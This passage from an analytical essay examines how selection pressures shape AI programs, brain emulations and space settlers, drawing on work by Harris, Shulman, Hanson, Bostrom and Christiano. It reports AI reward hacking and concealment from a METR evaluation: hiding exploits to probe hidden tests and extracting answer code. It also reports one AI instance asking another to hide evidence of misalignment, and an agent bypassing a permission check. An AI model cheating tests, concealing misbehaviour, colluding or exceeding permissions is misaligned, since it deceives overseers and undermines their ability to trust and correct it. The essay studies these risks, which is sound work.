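High fitness is good for people only if people reward the right things. Harris treats a program's usefulness to people, *U*, as uncertain, and writes μ(f) for the average usefulness of programs with fitness *f*. If μ is continuous and bounded, and the conditions of the main theorem hold, expected usefulness converges to μ(f*). But μ(f*) may be low. For example, programs of moderate fitness might be mostly honest and helpful, while the fittest succeed by fooling the people who assess them.

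If a single program with zero fitness could cause a catastrophe, a good average would not be enough, even if such programs became rare. Harris represents this case by setting usefulness to log *f*, which is minus infinity when *f* is zero, so even a tiny chance of one such program outweighs everything else.

His result on deception describes a program by two coordinates, its underlying capability *c* and its strategy for deceiving evaluators *d*. Fitness is the sum of what each contributes:

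f(c, d) = f_C(c) + f_D(d)

Capability and deception also evolve independently, so a deceptive program is neither better nor worse than an honest one at designing capable successors. Under η-locking and bounded fitness, average capability and average deception each converge to their maximum. This is because any reachable level of capability can occur with any reachable level of deception, so the fittest program has the most of both, and the population's average fitness can approach that program's fitness only if both averages approach their maximums.

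Suppose capability can contribute up to 8 to a program's fitness and deception up to 2. The best honest program then has fitness 8 and the best deceiver has 10. If they start with equal shares of the population, the honest lineage makes up 9.7% of it after ten generations and 1.1% after twenty. The two programs are equally capable, so people who looked only at the quality of their work would see no reason to prefer the honest one.

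The conclusion depends on both assumptions. If deceiving people took effort that a program could otherwise have spent on its work, the fittest program might have less than the maximum of both. If capable systems are better liars, which seems more likely, the sum understates the danger. Because f_D is a net reward, honesty could have the highest f_D if evaluators caught most deception and withdrew computing power from the programs responsible. By the same theorem, selection would then favour honesty, though it would still reward any deception the evaluators missed.

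### Would automated scoring help?

Harris provisionally concludes that purely automated assessment may reduce selection for deceiving people. If a program's computing power depends only on test results, it gains nothing by impressing anyone. Such assessment would exclude human judgements like the thumbs-up signal that helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. He adds that automated tests would still invite reward hacking.

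Two months later, METR (2026) published an evaluation that shows how large that problem can be. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted concealed source code that described the expected answer.

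METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
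| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. But a rule that gave computing power to whichever program passed the most tests would count the cheating as success, so willingness to cheat would add to fitness, just as deception does in Harris's sum.

Harris can reply that this is the reward hacking he warned of, and that fooling a test suite is different from fooling a person. But the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. People have to decide what counts as cheating and notice when it happens, and once they penalise it, a program gains by hiding it from them. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to conceal misbehaviour as well as to cheat. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such risks, cites experiments in which models that learned to hack their rewards went on to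 misbehave more broadly. If cheating and concealment develop together, selecting for cheating will also increase concealment, even where no human judgement enters the score.

METR nevertheless found it reassuring that people could easily detect the cheating, since they would probably have noticed more dangerous tendencies too. It would worry more if later models appeared to behave much better, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Its results concern a single model, and METR says that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

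Automated scoring is therefore only as good as its tests. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that bypasses a permission check and stores the trick as a reusable skill. If the evaluator rewards finished tasks and ignores permissions, later versions inherit the trick. The survey suggests making security checks part of the selection, so that an update that breaks the rules is rejected however well it scores. These checks would have to catch tricks that nobody has thought of yet, and automated checks are weakest against those.

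### What the model leaves out

Harris calls the model extremely simplified. Its programs don't communicate, form coalitions or respond to what people do, and they can't adjust their designs to the current population. Lineages can't combine, merge code or reuse parts of earlier systems. No one appears to have published a reply to the model, but other work shows that several of these omissions matter.

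Recombination already happens among coding agents. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026), an agent that had failed a task studied how an agent from another lineage approached it, then revised its own code. This, together with a method that compared an agent's results across several tasks, helped raise an open model's score on a programming benchmark from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing the model itself. The new agent counts as a descendant of the agent that was revised, although part of its success came from the other lineage. When a lineage dies out in Harris's sense, its influence may therefore survive through what other lineages learned from it, and its exponent would not show this.

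Designers who respond to the population could change the outcome even more. Suppose P's successors, still with fitness 1, see that Q's lineage is growing faster and start designing programs with fitness 2. From the second generation on, both lineages double each generation, and P's keeps 43% of the population forever instead of falling to 0.3% after ten generations. Harris's model allows programs that design this well, but not programs that do so in response to Q. AI designers might also try harder to pass on their values when few others share them, as parents do in Bisin and Verdier's model, which could prevent the takeovers that Harris's theorems predict.

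Automated checks are less reliable when AI systems can communicate with each other. The incidents that OpenAI reported to METR included attempts by an AI system to get another instance of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. The deceptive programs in Harris's model each act alone, so the model may understate how hard it would be to catch a group of them.

The model also leaves out rivalry among the people who allocate computing power. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) analyses a game in which two companies or countries each decide whether to start a process of AI systems building better AI systems. A player who starts the process gains a benefit of 1 and causes an expected harm of *r* to both players. If the harms add up, starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − *r* whatever the other does, so each player starts if *r* is below 1. When both start, each ends up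 with 1 − 2*r*. If *r* is above ½, this is worse than if neither had started. For values of *r* between ½ and 1, the game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off.

The game changes if the danger is shared, so that two such processes are no riskier than one. When *r* is above 1, neither player would start alone, but each would join in if the other had already started, because the danger would already be present. The game then has two stable outcomes, one where both players hold back and one where both go ahead. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be highly flammable, who both go on lighting candles because each expects the other to.

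## Emulated minds that can be copied exactly

Harris's main theorem relies on programs that can make unchanging copies of themselves. An emulation of a human brain could come close. Each copy would start with the original's memories, skills and values, so fidelity at the moment of copying would be 100%, compared with 73% for the more successful parents in the worked example of upbringing. The copies would still learn and change afterwards, as people do.

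This case depends on a technology that does not exist. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) require an emulation to reproduce the internal causes of behaviour as well as the behaviour. A language model trained on a woman's diary might imitate her style, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event she never wrote down. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method can yet record the individual signals of more than 90% of the neurons at once in any species. Researchers also don't know which biological details an emulation would need.

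In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and showed a virtual fly walking, cleaning its head and feeding. Троицкий вариант — Наука, a Russian science newspaper, examines the claim in *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), or "Can a brain be run from a map of its connections?". The brain model behind the demonstration takes from the real fly only which neurons connect and how many contacts they share. Its builders predicted its other properties with another model or set them to the same value for every neuron. Such a map also doesn't show how connections change with learning. After a wave of similar demonstrations in September, Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". Asimov Press' fairly optimistic essay *Building Brains on a Computer* predicts a human emulation in the next few decades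 but not the next few years.

### Save, copy and delete

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour emulations that accept being deleted. People work much better at some times than at others, so an emulation could save its state regularly and identify when it worked best. For each short task, it could run a copy from that moment, delete the copy afterwards, and use the same hardware for a fresh one. For longer jobs, a copy could learn what the job required and then save its state again.

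Shulman thinks that repeatedly running fresh copies of an emulation from its most productive hour might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. Suppose an emulation produces 10 units of work in its best hour, but averages 5 an hour over a 16-hour day and sleeps for the other eight. It produces 80 units a day. Starting a fresh copy every hour, saved at the beginning of that best hour, would produce 240 on the same hardware.

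Copying and deleting would also let experimenters improve emulations by trial and error. They could train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, build the next generation from those that performed best, and delete the rest. They could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most of these changes to damage the mind, but a few might make it more productive. Belyaev, by contrast, had to wait for his fox pups to grow up and could not choose how they varied.

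The same methods could produce workers with reliable values. Unlike parents, experimenters could check the result thoroughly. They could start copies of one emulation from the same saved state, put them through a thousand staged situations, and inspect the software as it ran. They would then need to stop the copies' values from changing on the job, which they could do by deleting each copy after a limited time.

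Suppose each hour of experience has a 0.01% chance of turning a copy against its employer. About 18% of copies that worked for 2,000 hours, roughly a year, would turn. If each copy were replaced after ten hours with a fresh one from the saved version, only about 0.1% would turn, and their disloyalty would end when they were replaced. But any disloyalty that the tests had missed in the saved version would be present in every copy.

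### Why an emulation might accept deletion

An emulation that wanted to go on living would try to escape. Shulman uses the term *superorganism* for a group of related emulations that are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. They might, for example, hold the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that what matters in survival is psychological connection and continuity. On that view, losing one copy while a version from the night before still exists might be no worse than forgetting a drunken evening.

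Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer that she dies. He acknowledges that the question concerns a person's future selves, not other copies made from the same original. A copy might also accept death for reasons other than its view of identity. A soldier who would die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her life and commitments.

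Even an emulation that cared only about its own future selves would have a reason to create altruists. Suppose A is about to split into B and C and cares about them equally. If B cares only about itself, it will take a gain of 1 even when C loses 5 as a result, which is a net loss of 4 to A. A therefore does best if B and C each value the other's welfare as much as their own, and would want to use any available training to make them do so.

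Care for siblings had to spread gradually by selection among animals, but A could produce it in one generation. A also differs from the parents Bisin and Verdier describe, whose imperfect empathy leads them to want children with values like their own. A wants B and C to care about their copy-siblings, even though it may not care about its own.

### Competition between superorganisms

If every member of a group is a recent copy of the same emulation, their values hardly differ, so selection within the group has almost nothing to act on. Competition shifts to the level of groups, much as it shifts from cells to whole bodies. Exact copying also makes the transmission term in the Price equation zero, except where someone deliberately alters the saved version. A difference between groups can therefore persist long enough for selection to act on it.

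Shulman expects selection to act quickly. Copying a skilled emulation is profitable as long as it earns more than its hardware costs to rent. More copies push wages down and rents up until workers earn just enough to pay for their hardware. Suppose hardware rents for 1.00 an hour and an ordinary emulation earns 1.00. A superorganism that gets work worth 1.05 from the same hardware can keep adding copies until the rent approaches 1.05, which the ordinary emulation can't pay.

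A 5% growth advantage took about 90 generations to prevail in the first worked example. Among emulations, a 5% productivity advantage could price rivals out as fast as the leading group can make copies and find hardware for them. Rivals with savings or their own hardware could last longer.

Superorganisms would also find it easier to profit from research. If an improved emulation copied itself without limit, wages would soon fall to subsistence and its creators would never recover the cost of their experiments. Members of a superorganism share its aims, so they would limit their own copying without patents or police to force them.

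A country could ban these practices, but Shulman thinks it would fall behind countries that allowed them. If two economies started equal and one doubled every five weeks while the other doubled every four, the slower one would be about a sixth of the size of the other after a year. Superorganisms might also be more willing to go to war. If a surprise attack would destroy the enemy but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population, self-interested individuals would be horrified, whereas a superorganism could rebuild its numbers from saved copies.

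Shulman concludes that superorganisms would come to predominate unless a *singleton* prevented it. A singleton is a single decision-making authority at the highest level, able to prevent or govern competition below it.

### Fixed values or risky changes

Superorganisms could themselves create a singleton. Copies of one trusted emulation could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, perhaps with one copy watching every other resident. Regularly replacing the copies with the saved version would keep their ideology from drifting. The copies could protect a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarian regime equally well.

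Rival powers could use similar methods to enforce treaties. Each would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, whose members could independently warn the outside world of a violation. The inspectors would send only short public messages, to prevent hidden codes, and would regularly return to their saved states. A country could then admit foreign inspectors without fearing that they would use what they learned to attack it. Shulman suggests that enough agreements of this kind could amount to a global singleton.

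Without one, competition could force emulations to make risky changes to their own minds. Suppose each alteration raises productivity by 10% but has a 5% chance of changing an emulation's values without anyone noticing. With wages at subsistence, a lineage that refused the alteration could not pay its rent. After 20 alterations, only about 36% of lineages would still have their original values, and exact copying would preserve the changed values just as faithfully.

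Shulman therefore recommends choosing, testing and training the first emulations for benevolence, in the hope that they form a singleton before competition changes them. He made the same argument about intelligent software in general in a January 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

### Hanson's reply

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, responded to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a 2011 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He doubted that shared values would extend nearly as far as Shulman supposed. He argued that successful systems in nature and human society share values closely on small scales and much less on large ones. For example, a brain is more unified than a family, and a firm more than a nation. As the parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, their values may diverge, and finding and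 correcting the differences could take a lot of resources.

He also thought that relying on short-lived copies of a single emulation would slow innovation. If copies learned different jobs, their skills would be hard to merge back into one mind. An emulation chosen for its average performance might be much worse at each job than a specialist.

Hanson also did not think that emulations had to be loyal to a superorganism to cooperate. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land yielded too little, yet property rights, contracts and trade still let them work together. Before copying itself, an emulation could agree that each copy would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. This would favour emulations that accept such terms peacefully, but this requires much less than loyalty to a superorganism. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to protect themselves from other people's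 copies.

Five years later, in *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) predicted that wages would fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware once companies could choose among emulations of 1,000 people and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. He told Gizmodo that the wage must also cover each copy's share of the cost of training. If training costs $1 million and there are a million copies, each copy's share is only a dollar, so it makes sense to train one emulation intensively and copy it many times.

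Short-lived copies called "spurs" do most of the work in this world. According to the *Introduction* and opening chapters of the book, emulations ask whether they want to remember what a spur did, not whether it should die. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever they might have learned is lost. All the copies of one person form a "clan", and the 1,000 most productive clans earn most of the wages.

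Hanson's spurs thus do much of what the members of Shulman's superorganisms do. In his reply to Shulman, Hanson had already conceded that copies trained for the same range of work would more easily share values. The remaining disagreement between Hanson and Shulman is about a few premises.

| Question | Shulman | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| Can copies keep the same values cheaply? | Yes, through testing, deletion and fresh copies | Perhaps among copies trained for similar work, but not across a whole civilisation |
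| Does close cooperation require shared values? | Often, especially where no law applies | Mostly not, because property, contracts and trade are enough |
| What limits the size of the winning groups? | Little, short of a singleton | The need for specialists, and firms and cities that distrust large clans |

In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson supports the last point with history. Relatives cooperate well, yet industrial societies had to weaken family clans because they favoured their own members and discouraged people from moving to new jobs. He expects firms run by emulations to avoid depending on any one clan for the same reasons.

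This history is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests, because families could not restore disloyal members to an earlier version, as a superorganism can. His point about innovation is harder to answer. A superorganism loses whatever its specialists learn unless it saves it, and saving what they have learned also saves any changes in their values. But contracts and property rights need someone to enforce them, and Shulman's argument is most persuasive between rival states, where nobody enforces them.

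### Who gets copied first

Even in Hanson's version, the population's values could change enormously before any copy drifted. About eight billion people are alive, and most emulations would descend from around 1,000 of them, whom Hanson expects to be workaholics as capable as Olympic medallists or heads of state. Suppose one person in 1,000 would happily work most waking hours for a subsistence wage, and all the founders are such people. Selection alone would then raise the trait's share of the working population from 0.1% to 100% in one step. Selection was slow in the first worked example only because the advantage was small, and it can change a population as fast as design can when very few people leave successors.

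The outcome would depend on who chose the founders. In a 2016 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that humans would initially control which brains they copied and the circumstances of the copies. He expected people to feel little sympathy for emulations, so he thought that a large majority of emulations would in effect be slaves "with little human personality". Hanson had already argued in his book that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves. That may be true, but employers who don't own their workers could still prefer obedient ones.

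### What competition might remove

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) asks whether the winners of such a competition would have lives worth living. He sees no good reason to trust evolution to produce a desirable result, though he does not predict that their lives would not be worth living.

In one of his scenarios, emulations save money by buying arithmetic, language and eventually decision-making from specialised modules. Those that insist on doing their own thinking have higher costs and gradually lose ground. The result could be a rich and complex economy with no conscious beings. In another scenario, minds remain conscious but spend all their time on repetitive work, because humour, love and play no longer help anyone compete.

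People dance and tell jokes partly to show off their abilities, so some of this behaviour might survive as a signal. Bostrom is sceptical because emulations would not need to attract mates to reproduce, and they could hire an auditor to inspect their minds and certify their abilities.

Hanson is more optimistic, largely because he thinks brains are too complicated for anyone to reorganise. In an interview with Horgan, *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he said that emulations would inherit their desires from the "spaghetti code" that evolution gave humans. In his book, he predicts that they will work hard but mostly be glad to exist. He adds that they may lose some interest in art, sex and parenting, and that their era may last only a year or two before something stranger follows. If he is right, the brain's complexity may protect human psychology only briefly.

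Exact copying offers little protection against Bostrom's scenarios. He accepts that emulations could eliminate random mutations by checking each copy before running it. But minds change as they learn, and new combinations of modules may have unexpected effects. Some people alive today would also gladly give up leisure to make more copies of themselves. Even with no copying errors, if their emulations started as one in a million and doubled every month while all others doubled every two months, they would be half the population in about 40 months.

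### Bostrom's case for a singleton

Bostrom thinks it impractical to keep such people out of the population, so he proposes changing what makes an emulation successful. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep their human interests. But a country that did this would be less productive than its rivals, and selection would resume between countries. Some countries might foresee this and abandon the policy before they had lost anything. Similarly, OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings changed GPT-4o to please users before any of them had left.

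Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because it would have no competitors to punish it for putting other goals ahead of productivity. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, an alliance, a powerful machine or even a moral code with provisions for its own enforcement. In *What is a Singleton?*, he adds that one would exist if all advanced cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values. A singleton could leave most of daily life alone and tolerate purely productive agents, as long as they did not crowd out everyone else.

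Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton could become a global and permanent tyranny. Shulman's identical police officers show how this might happen, since the resets that protected a good constitution from drift would protect a bad one just as well. A singleton would therefore end the danger of uncontrolled competition, but if the wrong authority were chosen, the mistake could not be corrected.

Hanson doubts that anyone could control evolution soon. In *The Age of Em*, he argues that doing so would mean controlling almost all reproduction worldwide, which is far beyond our present ability to coordinate. He adds that partial control could backfire by favouring those who evade it. If 99% of emulations obeyed a law that kept their number constant, while the other 1% evaded it and doubled every month, the evaders would be a majority within seven months.

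Whether a singleton is needed also depends on what it is supposed to protect. With secure property rights, minds that still enjoyed art and friendship might survive indefinitely on what they owned, even as they became a tiny fraction of the population. Someone who mainly wants such lives to continue could accept that outcome. It would not satisfy Bostrom, because more competitive agents would take the unclaimed resources that could have supported far more of these lives. Most of those resources lie beyond Earth, and Shulman warns that a singleton might have to form before emulations dispersed into space, since coordination could become infeasible afterwards.

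## Patient agents and the settlement of space

The emulations in Bostrom's scenarios lose ground because they spend time and money on art, friendship or thinking for themselves, while their rivals put everything into growth. But an agent that values these things can put them off until later and grow as fast as its rivals in the meantime. In 2013 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used this reasoning to argue that natural selection favours patience but hardly affects what agents want when they are equally patient.

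### Different goals, same behaviour

Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. If the first agent starts making people happy while the second expands, the second will end up with nearly everything. If the first agent plans ahead, it would foresee this and gather resources, defend itself, and perhaps join with others to stop its rival's expansion. It would start making people happy only once its share was secure. Until then, an observer could hardly tell the two agents apart.

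Two agents that behave alike are equally fit, even if their aims differ. But the resources also have to reach someone who still holds the original aim, so Christiano's argument has a second condition, that agents can pass their own values to their successors. If both conditions hold, patient lineages keep the same shares relative to one another indefinitely. Competition then no longer affects which values are common, a state called *decoupling*.

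Patience still matters, because agents that care mainly about next year will spend their resources on next year. Christiano points out that patient investors accumulate more wealth, that people who care about the future may have more children to influence it, and that some politicians will give up a victory today to shape the government of the next century. He expects that the people with the most influence on the world in a thousand years will be those who care today about what happens then.

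### Why history looks different

Evolution on Earth has plainly favoured some animal desires over others. One of Christiano's two explanations is that animals don't choose their actions by working backwards from a distant goal. Evolution could not build long-range planners, so it produced drives, such as hunger and lust, that lead to offspring when an animal follows them. An animal with different drives behaves differently and leaves a different number of offspring, so selection on behaviour is also selection on values. Christiano sees something similar in organisations. Those that value expansion for its own sake grow aggressively, while those that expand as a means to other ends struggle to do so without compromising their values.

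The second explanation is that people who care about the distant future can't reliably pass their aims on to their children, a problem the parents in Bisin and Verdier's model also face. Founding an institution doesn't solve this, because its aims drift towards those of the people available to hire. If a foundation replaces a tenth of its staff each year with people of average views, only about 12% of the staff the founder chose remain after 20 years.

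The argument is therefore a prediction about agents unlike any that have existed. Emulations restored from saved copies might satisfy both conditions for a while. Harris's locked programs satisfy the second but not necessarily the first, since a program can copy itself perfectly without planning.

### Patient investors

Economists have modeled selection for patience precisely. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) studied traders who differ in their tastes, patience and beliefs about the future. They proved that when markets are complete, meaning people can trade claims on every possible outcome, only patience and beliefs determine which traders survive in the long run.

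The standard measure of patience is the discount factor β. A trader with a β of 0.96 values a benefit one period from now at 96% of the same benefit today. If her utility is the logarithm of her consumption, she does best to consume a fraction 1 − β of her wealth each period and invest the rest. With a gross return of R, her wealth then grows by a factor of βR per period. When two traders earn the same return, R cancels out, and the ratio of their wealth after *t* periods is

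w₁(t)/w₂(t) = (β₁/β₂)ᵗ × w₁(0)/w₂(0)

Suppose patient traders with a discount factor β of 0.99 start with 1% of all wealth, and everyone else has a β of 0.96. The ratio of the patient traders' wealth to everyone else's grows by a factor of 0.99/0.96, or about 1.031, each period. The patient traders own half of everything after ln 99 / ln 1.031, or about 150 periods, and 99% after another 150. If a period is a year, this is slower than an AI company's release schedule but faster than biological evolution.

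Traders with mistaken beliefs lose money to those who know better, which can outweigh their patience. In *The Market Organism*, a paper from the same year, Blume and Easley combine the two effects in a survival index:

survival index = ln β − I

Here *I* is the relative entropy, which measures how far a trader's beliefs are from the true probabilities. Traders whose index is below the highest in the market eventually consume almost nothing. Suppose traders bet on a fair coin and the patient trader believes heads has a 60% chance. Her *I* is 0.020, so her index is −0.030. An impatient trader who knows the coin is fair has an index of −0.041, so the patient trader still wins. If she believed heads had a 65% chance, her index would fall to −0.057 and she would lose. Sandroni (2000) showed in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* that accuracy decides the outcome among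 traders who have the same discount factor and choose how much to save.

These results support an important part of Christiano's argument by showing that a trader's utility function, which describes how much she gains from extra consumption, has no effect on whether she survives. But the model has only one good, so its traders can differ in their attitudes to risk but not in which goods they want.

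The results also need strong assumptions. Blume and Easley assume that total resources stay within fixed bounds, and say that their conclusions may fail if resources grow too fast. When markets are incomplete, utility functions can also affect which traders survive, and a trader who saves too much because she is overoptimistic can come to dominate, since selection in such a market rewards mistaken saving as well as patient saving.

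Each trader also lives forever with unchanging preferences, so the model assumes that values are preserved perfectly. If patient traders were instead a small minority of mortal families, losing just over 3% of their wealth to impatient heirs each period would cancel their advantage.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) discusses a related question about competition between people and AI systems that do not share their values. The name comes from game theory. In some symmetrical games where an extra move can never hurt, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy herself.

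The assumption is that people can convert any good plan for shaping the distant future into a plan for gaining flexible influence, which they can use later for whatever they decide they want. Suppose AI systems with alien goals control 1% of the world's resources, while people control the other 99% and have equally capable AI systems working for them. If the alien systems find an excellent way to gain influence, people can use the same method and should still end up with about 99% of the influence.

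Christiano was interested in how this could fail. He thought the most obvious exception was alignment, since people can't copy a strategy if they can't build AI systems that will carry it out for them. People may also care less about the distant future than the alien systems do. Christiano handles this by counting only the part of each agent's preferences that concerns the long term. People then start with a smaller share, but after this one-time loss the two sides keep pace. In the discussion that followed, he added that people might hand resources to an unaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time".

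Wei Dai, a computer engineer, thought the one-time loss could be very serious. If people would care far more about the long term after careful reflection, then by the time they finish reflecting, they might already have lost much of what they would then want. He also saw a tension between obedience and competitiveness, because an AI that follows its user's short-term wishes will also carry out the user's mistakes, while a rival with its own long-term goal will not.

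Christiano replied that he meant something closer to a request to make money and keep the user in control of it, not a wish to start a car company because the user has heard that car companies are profitable. This answers the objection only if the AI understands the request as its user would after reflection, and a user who can't follow the AI's strategy has to trust that it does.

### Hanson's race to the frontier

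Space is a hard test for Christiano's argument, because distant settlers could not easily govern one another and the rewards for growth would be enormous. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models how selection would work there. In the model, "seeds" travel to "oases", such as stars, and grow into colonies that launch more seeds. The first seed to reach an oasis owns it. Hanson also assumes that colonists' values vary or mutate, colonies act independently, and the process has continued for a very long time.

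Under these conditions, the colonists at the leading edge are those whose ancestors kept up the highest average speed, since any who lingered or flew more slowly have dropped behind. Hanson derives how much such colonists would sacrifice for speed. If a colony launches N seeds and one in A survives the journey, the colony has N/A successors on average. A lineage with two successors per colony could give up the second and use the resources to move faster, for example by launching earlier with fewer seeds. Its descendants would pull ahead, and others could then do the same. The process stops only when N/A equals 1, so a colony at the front that can launch a trillion seeds accepts a one-in-a-trillion chance that any given seed survives.

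Such odds make sturdy seeds extremely valuable. If the risk of destruction is the same for every light-year, halving that risk reduces the number of seeds needed for one to survive to its square root. A trillion ordinary seeds are then worth a million that can travel twice as far, or a thousand that can travel four times as far. Colonists would therefore spend up to a million times more resources on each seed to double its range. In this way settlers burn the cosmic commons, consuming whole oases to move the frontier forward a little faster.

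Hanson's colonists will wait any length of time for an investment whose returns keep up with the frontier, but they discount returns that arrive after the frontier has passed. In two cases that Hanson analysed, settlers should not leave home in earnest until growth there has begun to slow.

Most of the settled universe would lie behind the frontier, so what happens there matters more for the final result than what happens at the frontier itself. In Hanson's model, few colonists stay behind, and those who do try to catch up. Wei Dai questioned this in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, a mailing-list exchange of March 1998, suggesting that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders of each region and leave the interior almost untouched. Hanson doubted that the interior would stay untouched for long but said that someone would have to build a model to find out. Under his own model,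 a wave of colonists could have passed our solar system long ago without staying.

### Shulman's reply

Shulman thinks settlers could keep values other than expansion with almost no disadvantage. He imagines two neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at about the same time. The "Locusts" want only to expand, while the "Eudaimonians" want to turn star systems into homes for people with rich, happy lives. He argues that the Eudaimonians should travel as fast as they can until they reach the most distant galaxies available, and only then use their resources to create those lives.

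Their probes would have to carry this plan. Any self-replicating probe needs a sophisticated AI, star maps and a store of technical knowledge, which Shulman guesses might fill many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Adding an instruction to create happy lives later might increase that store by one part in a billion. An instruction to obey orders that follow behind the frontier could be even shorter. Since data would be a small part of the probe's mass, Shulman estimates that the extra instruction might slow it by one part in a trillion. After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, and variations in the distances between stars would matter far more than that gap.

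Shulman accepts that Eudaimonians would burn some of the commons themselves if it won them more resources in the end. But extra speed would gain them less and less as the universe filled up. They would have no reason to burn the last oases, since there would be nowhere further to go.

Hanson largely accepted the reasoning. He replied that a group with a large share of the early frontier could control a large share of the unburned resources if it competed as aggressively as everyone else until it had fallen too far behind for more racing to help. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

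### The cost of other values

The dispute depends on how much other values slow a lineage down and how long the competition lasts. If two lineages start with equal holdings and one grows slower by a fraction *p*, the slower one doubles (1 − p)n times while its rival doubles *n* times. It ends with 2^(−pn) times its rival's holdings.

| How much more slowly it grows | After 100 doublings by its rival | After 1,000 doublings |
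|---|---|---|
| One part in a trillion | Almost equal | Almost equal |
| 0.1% | 93% | 50% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.1% | Practically nothing |

A finite universe limits how many times a lineage can double its territory. A lineage that starts with one star and ends with a billion trillion has doubled about 70 times. If it grew 1% more slowly than a rival, the rival would end up with about 1.6 times as much territory, which most altruists could tolerate.

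But a slower civilisation loses more than this in a race for territory, because the faster side can go around it. Suppose two civilisations start at the same moment, 10 light-years apart, and each keeps whatever it reaches first. If neither can block the other, the slower one gets a roughly spherical region with a radius of about 10/(2p) light-years, where p is the fraction by which it is slower. With a speed penalty of 1%, that radius is only 500 light-years. With Shulman's penalty of one part in a trillion, it would be five trillion light-years, far beyond the reach of either side, so they would split the reachable universe almost evenly.

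With a penalty of one part in two billion, the slower side still gets nearly a third of that universe if it extends 10 billion light-years. Shulman's estimate could therefore be several hundred times too low without changing his conclusion. If it were a million times too low, the Locusts would take nearly everything. His case also depends on the expansion of the universe, which carries distant galaxies out of reach. In an endless universe full of free resources, even the smallest penalty would eventually decide the outcome.

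The number of generations affects fidelity as well as growth. A fleet that crossed a billion light-years in hops of 10 light-years would pass through 100 million generations. If each generation had a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the plan, nearly 10% of lineages would end up with a corrupted plan. Shulman expects error-correcting codes to make harmful copying errors far rarer than they are in living things. Settlers might also need very few generations. *Relativistic Colonization* describes an argument by Armstrong and Sandberg that one solar system has enough energy and material to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy, where the probe's descendants would spread from star to star. *Space races* notes that Hanson's short hops allow many generations of evolutionary pressure, compared with only a few in long-range settlement.

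Settlers can't wait until the race is over to act on some of their values. A commenter on Shulman's argument asked what would happen if the probes themselves could suffer, each feeling as if it were starving when it ran out of energy. Shulman thought this would change little, because probes would consist mostly of fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for computation. But a civilisation that refused to build suffering probes would have to accept any resulting disadvantage during the race, as would one that refused to break promises or seize an inhabited planet. Christiano's argument therefore works better for values about the final outcome than for values about how to get there.

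Settlers also have to hold what they have taken. If attackers have the advantage in space, a civilisation can never stop arming itself and turn its resources to its other goals. Shulman thinks interstellar distances would help defenders, but concedes that the need for defence might interfere with very long-term plans, such as waiting trillions of years for the universe to cool so that computers can run more efficiently. In that case, he says, settlers could at least use up their resources quickly.

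Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, returned to the problem of the Locusts and looked for ways good values might be at an inherent disadvantage. Such a disadvantage might come from demands on resources that settlers can't put off. Shulman's calculation shows that storing a good intention takes few resources, but it does not include the resources needed to act on one throughout the race.

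### Would descendants come to want only descendants?

In a later blog post, *On Evolved Values*, Hanson predicts that with enough further evolution our descendants will know directly and abstractly that they value having more descendants. He argues that a single abstract goal would work better in varied and changing environments than the present jumble of human drives, because its holders could reason about which actions serve it.

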